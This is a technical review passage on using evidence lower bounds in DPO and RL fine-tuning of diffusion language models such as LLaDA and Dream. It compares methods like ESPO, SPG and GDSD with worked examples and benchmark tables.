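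Replacing each log-likelihood in the preference margin with its evidence lower bound (ELBO) introduces an error: ELBO margin − true margin = β[gap of π on y_l − gap of π on y_w + gap of π_ref on y_w − gap of π_ref on y_l]. Here y_w is the preferred response, y_l is the rejected one, and each gap is the true log-likelihood minus the ELBO. Because the gaps enter with both signs, the ELBO margin can be larger or smaller than the true margin.

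Subtracting an underestimate makes the result too high. Two of the gaps are added and two are subtracted, so their total can be positive or negative.

A single mistake in the two-token example produces errors in both directions. Suppose that after revealing A as the second token, the network predicts A as the first token with probability 0.5 instead of 0.857. AA then has probability 0.6 when revealed from the left and 0.35 from the right, and BA has 0.1 from the left and 0.35 from the right. BB still has 0.1 either way. The ELBO is exact for the uniform reference, and β is 1.

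| Pair | True margin | Margin from the ELBOs |
|---|---|---|
| AA against BA | 0.747 | 0.896 |
| AA against BB | 1.558 | 1.522 |

Training can also lower a rejected response's ELBO mostly by widening the gap between the ELBO and the true log-probability. If the response has probability 0.1 in both orders, cutting one of these probabilities to 0.001 lowers the ELBO as much as a tenfold drop in the response's probability would, but the actual probability falls only from 0.1 to about 0.05. *SPG* (2025) shows that the gradient of the lower bound is steepest for the smaller of two such probabilities, so lowering the bound mostly reduces the probability that is already small. *SPG* therefore uses a lower bound to raise the likelihood of good responses and an upper bound to lower that of bad ones.

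Zhu and colleagues, citing earlier work, call the gap negligible for a well-trained model and argue that DPO's symmetric form reduces what remains. If the policy and reference have similar gaps on each response, the errors mostly cancel. But their theorems concern the noise from estimating each ELBO with a few random maskings, and don't limit how much the two gaps can diverge during training.

To reduce that noise, the method uses eight maskings per response and applies the same ones to the policy and the reference. Training on 350,000 preference pairs raised LLaDA's score from 78.6% to 83.3% on GSM8K and from 10.0% to 14.3% on Arena-Hard. Using eight maskings instead of one cut the variance of the estimated margin from 44 to 1.0. With one masking, the GSM8K score was only 80.1%.

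Sharing maskings between the policy and reference greatly reduced the variance but had much less effect on the scores. With four maskings, using separate ones raised the variance from 2.2 to 2,184, while GSM8K fell only from 82.8% to 82.0% and Arena-Hard rose from 13.9% to 15.6%. With noise that large, DPO's gradient weight is close to either zero or one, almost at random, yet training still worked. None of these runs tested the effect of the gap between the ELBO and the true log-probability, since all of them used the ELBO.

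Later papers also use ELBOs for preference training. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (Jindal, Sang and colleagues, 2025) uses them with separate good and bad examples instead of pairs. *LLaDA2.0* (2025) reports applying DPO with ELBOs to models of up to 100 billion parameters, using 1.5 million pairs and β = 0.1.

### One ratio for the whole response

The ELBO is a sum over tokens, so it is tempting to use each token's term as that token's log-probability in GRPO. Ou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective*, object that only the total is a bound on anything. Their method, ESPO, uses one ratio per response,

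exp[(ELBO under π − ELBO under the old policy)/T],

where T is the number of tokens. As in GSPO, dividing by T stabilizes training but means that the ratio is no longer an importance weight, even if the ELBOs are exact.

On Sudoku, Ou and colleagues compared token-level and response-level ratios, computing each either by treating tokens as independent or by using the ELBO. Models trained with either ratio failed to learn when tokens were treated as independent. With the ELBO, training on the token-level ratio improved at first and then collapsed, while training on the response-level ratio was stable and earned the highest reward.

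Noise explains the collapse at least as well as the objection about token terms does. As with GRPO and GSPO, token-level and response-level ratios are almost the same for small changes but differ when single terms are large. Suppose a random masking hides one token out of 256. The estimator multiplies that token's log-probability by 256, so a change of 0.02 becomes 5.12 and the token's ratio becomes 167. Averaging over the response before exponentiating gives a ratio of 1.02.

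The same sensitivity affected the KL penalty. The k3 estimator contains an exponential and k2 only a square, so if a response's ELBO is 10 lower under the policy than under the reference, k3 is about 22,000 and k2 is 50. In the Sudoku test, k3 produced extreme spikes in the gradient and the reward stayed low. With k1, the reward collapsed to zero partway through training. Training with k2 was stable and reached the highest reward. Ou and colleagues also justify k2 by its unbiased gradient, but with ELBOs in place of true log-probabilities, the gradient is unbiased only if the bound is tight. Squaring a noisy estimate also adds the variance of the noise to the penalty.

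ESPO raised LLaDA's average accuracy on Sudoku from 15.7% to 86.0%, while diffu-GRPO reached only 22.2%. Treating tokens as independent worked better with Dream, a 7B masked diffusion model. There, diffu-GRPO raised Sudoku accuracy from 8.5% to 61.7%, and ESPO reached 71.8%.

### Successors in 2026

*LLaDA2.1* (2026) describes large-scale reinforcement learning that uses the ELBO for blocks of text. *Efficient and Stable Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Language Models* substitutes token-level ELBO terms for token likelihoods, despite the objection from Ou and colleagues. It also aims to reduce variance by changing how the model generates text.

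Another option is to apply the chain rule to denoising steps instead of token positions. Each step's probability is available, so the policy gradient splits exactly into one term per step. According to Ou and colleagues, this is sound but requires a separate pass through the network for each of 50 to 1,000 steps. *Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion LLMs with Entropy-Guided Step Selection and Stepwise Advantages* (Kunde, Doudi and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation with approximations made after the exact split. It updates on selected steps and estimates each step's advantage from a one-step completion of the text.

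*GDSD* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) avoids likelihood ratios. It identifies two errors in earlier methods. The ELBO differs from the likelihood, and practical samplers, which choose which tokens to keep, don't follow the distribution that the ELBO describes. The *GDSD* method takes the old network's predictions for a partly masked response, shifts their log-probabilities by the response's advantage, and trains the new network to match the result by least squares.

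GDSD still assumes independence. The network predicts hidden tokens separately, so its distribution over them is a product. The target is generally not a product, because the advantage depends on the whole response, although the proof in the paper's appendix treats the target as a product. Starting from the uniform reference in the two-token example, the best least-squares fit with both tokens masked gives A a probability of 0.776 in the first position and 0.634 in the second, instead of 0.8 and 0.7. Revealing the tokens one at a time in random order then produces AA with probability 0.563 rather than 0.600. Because the fit is imperfect, the result still depends on which responses the sampler produces.

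Matching the target with a forward KL would give the correct 0.8 and 0.7, and so 0.600 for AA. Tang and colleagues show that this is equivalent to weighting the ELBO by the exponential of the advantage, as the earlier methods wd1 and DMPO do. They criticize such weighting because the model learns little from bad responses. In their LLaDA results, averaged over three response lengths, GDSD performs better.

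| Method | Substitute for the likelihood | Sudoku | Countdown | GSM8K | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 15.7 | 18.7 | 75.9 | 37.0 |
| diffu-GRPO | Independent tokens | 22.2 | 33.9 | 78.0 | 37.7 |
| DMPO | Weighted ELBO | 25.6 | 77.0 | 80.8 | 37.0 |
| SPG | Lower and upper bounds | 82.4 | 69.9 | 84.2 | 38.4 |
| ESPO | ELBO for the whole response | 86.0 | 81.0 | 82.4 | 39.5 |
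| GDSD | None | 89.4 | 83.1 | 85.4 | 40.6 |

The large differences are on the two planning tasks, while the spread on MATH500 is under four points. Reported baseline scores also vary between papers. Tang and colleagues list wd1 at 53.9% on Sudoku, whereas Ou and colleagues report 23.1% for the same model and task. On Dream, GDSD led ESPO by 9.5 points on Sudoku and 0.7 on Countdown. Centering the network's outputs, a change meant to remove the partition function properly, widened those leads to 19.6 and 16.7 points. On LLaDA, the same change raised the Sudoku score but lowered scores on Countdown and both math tests.
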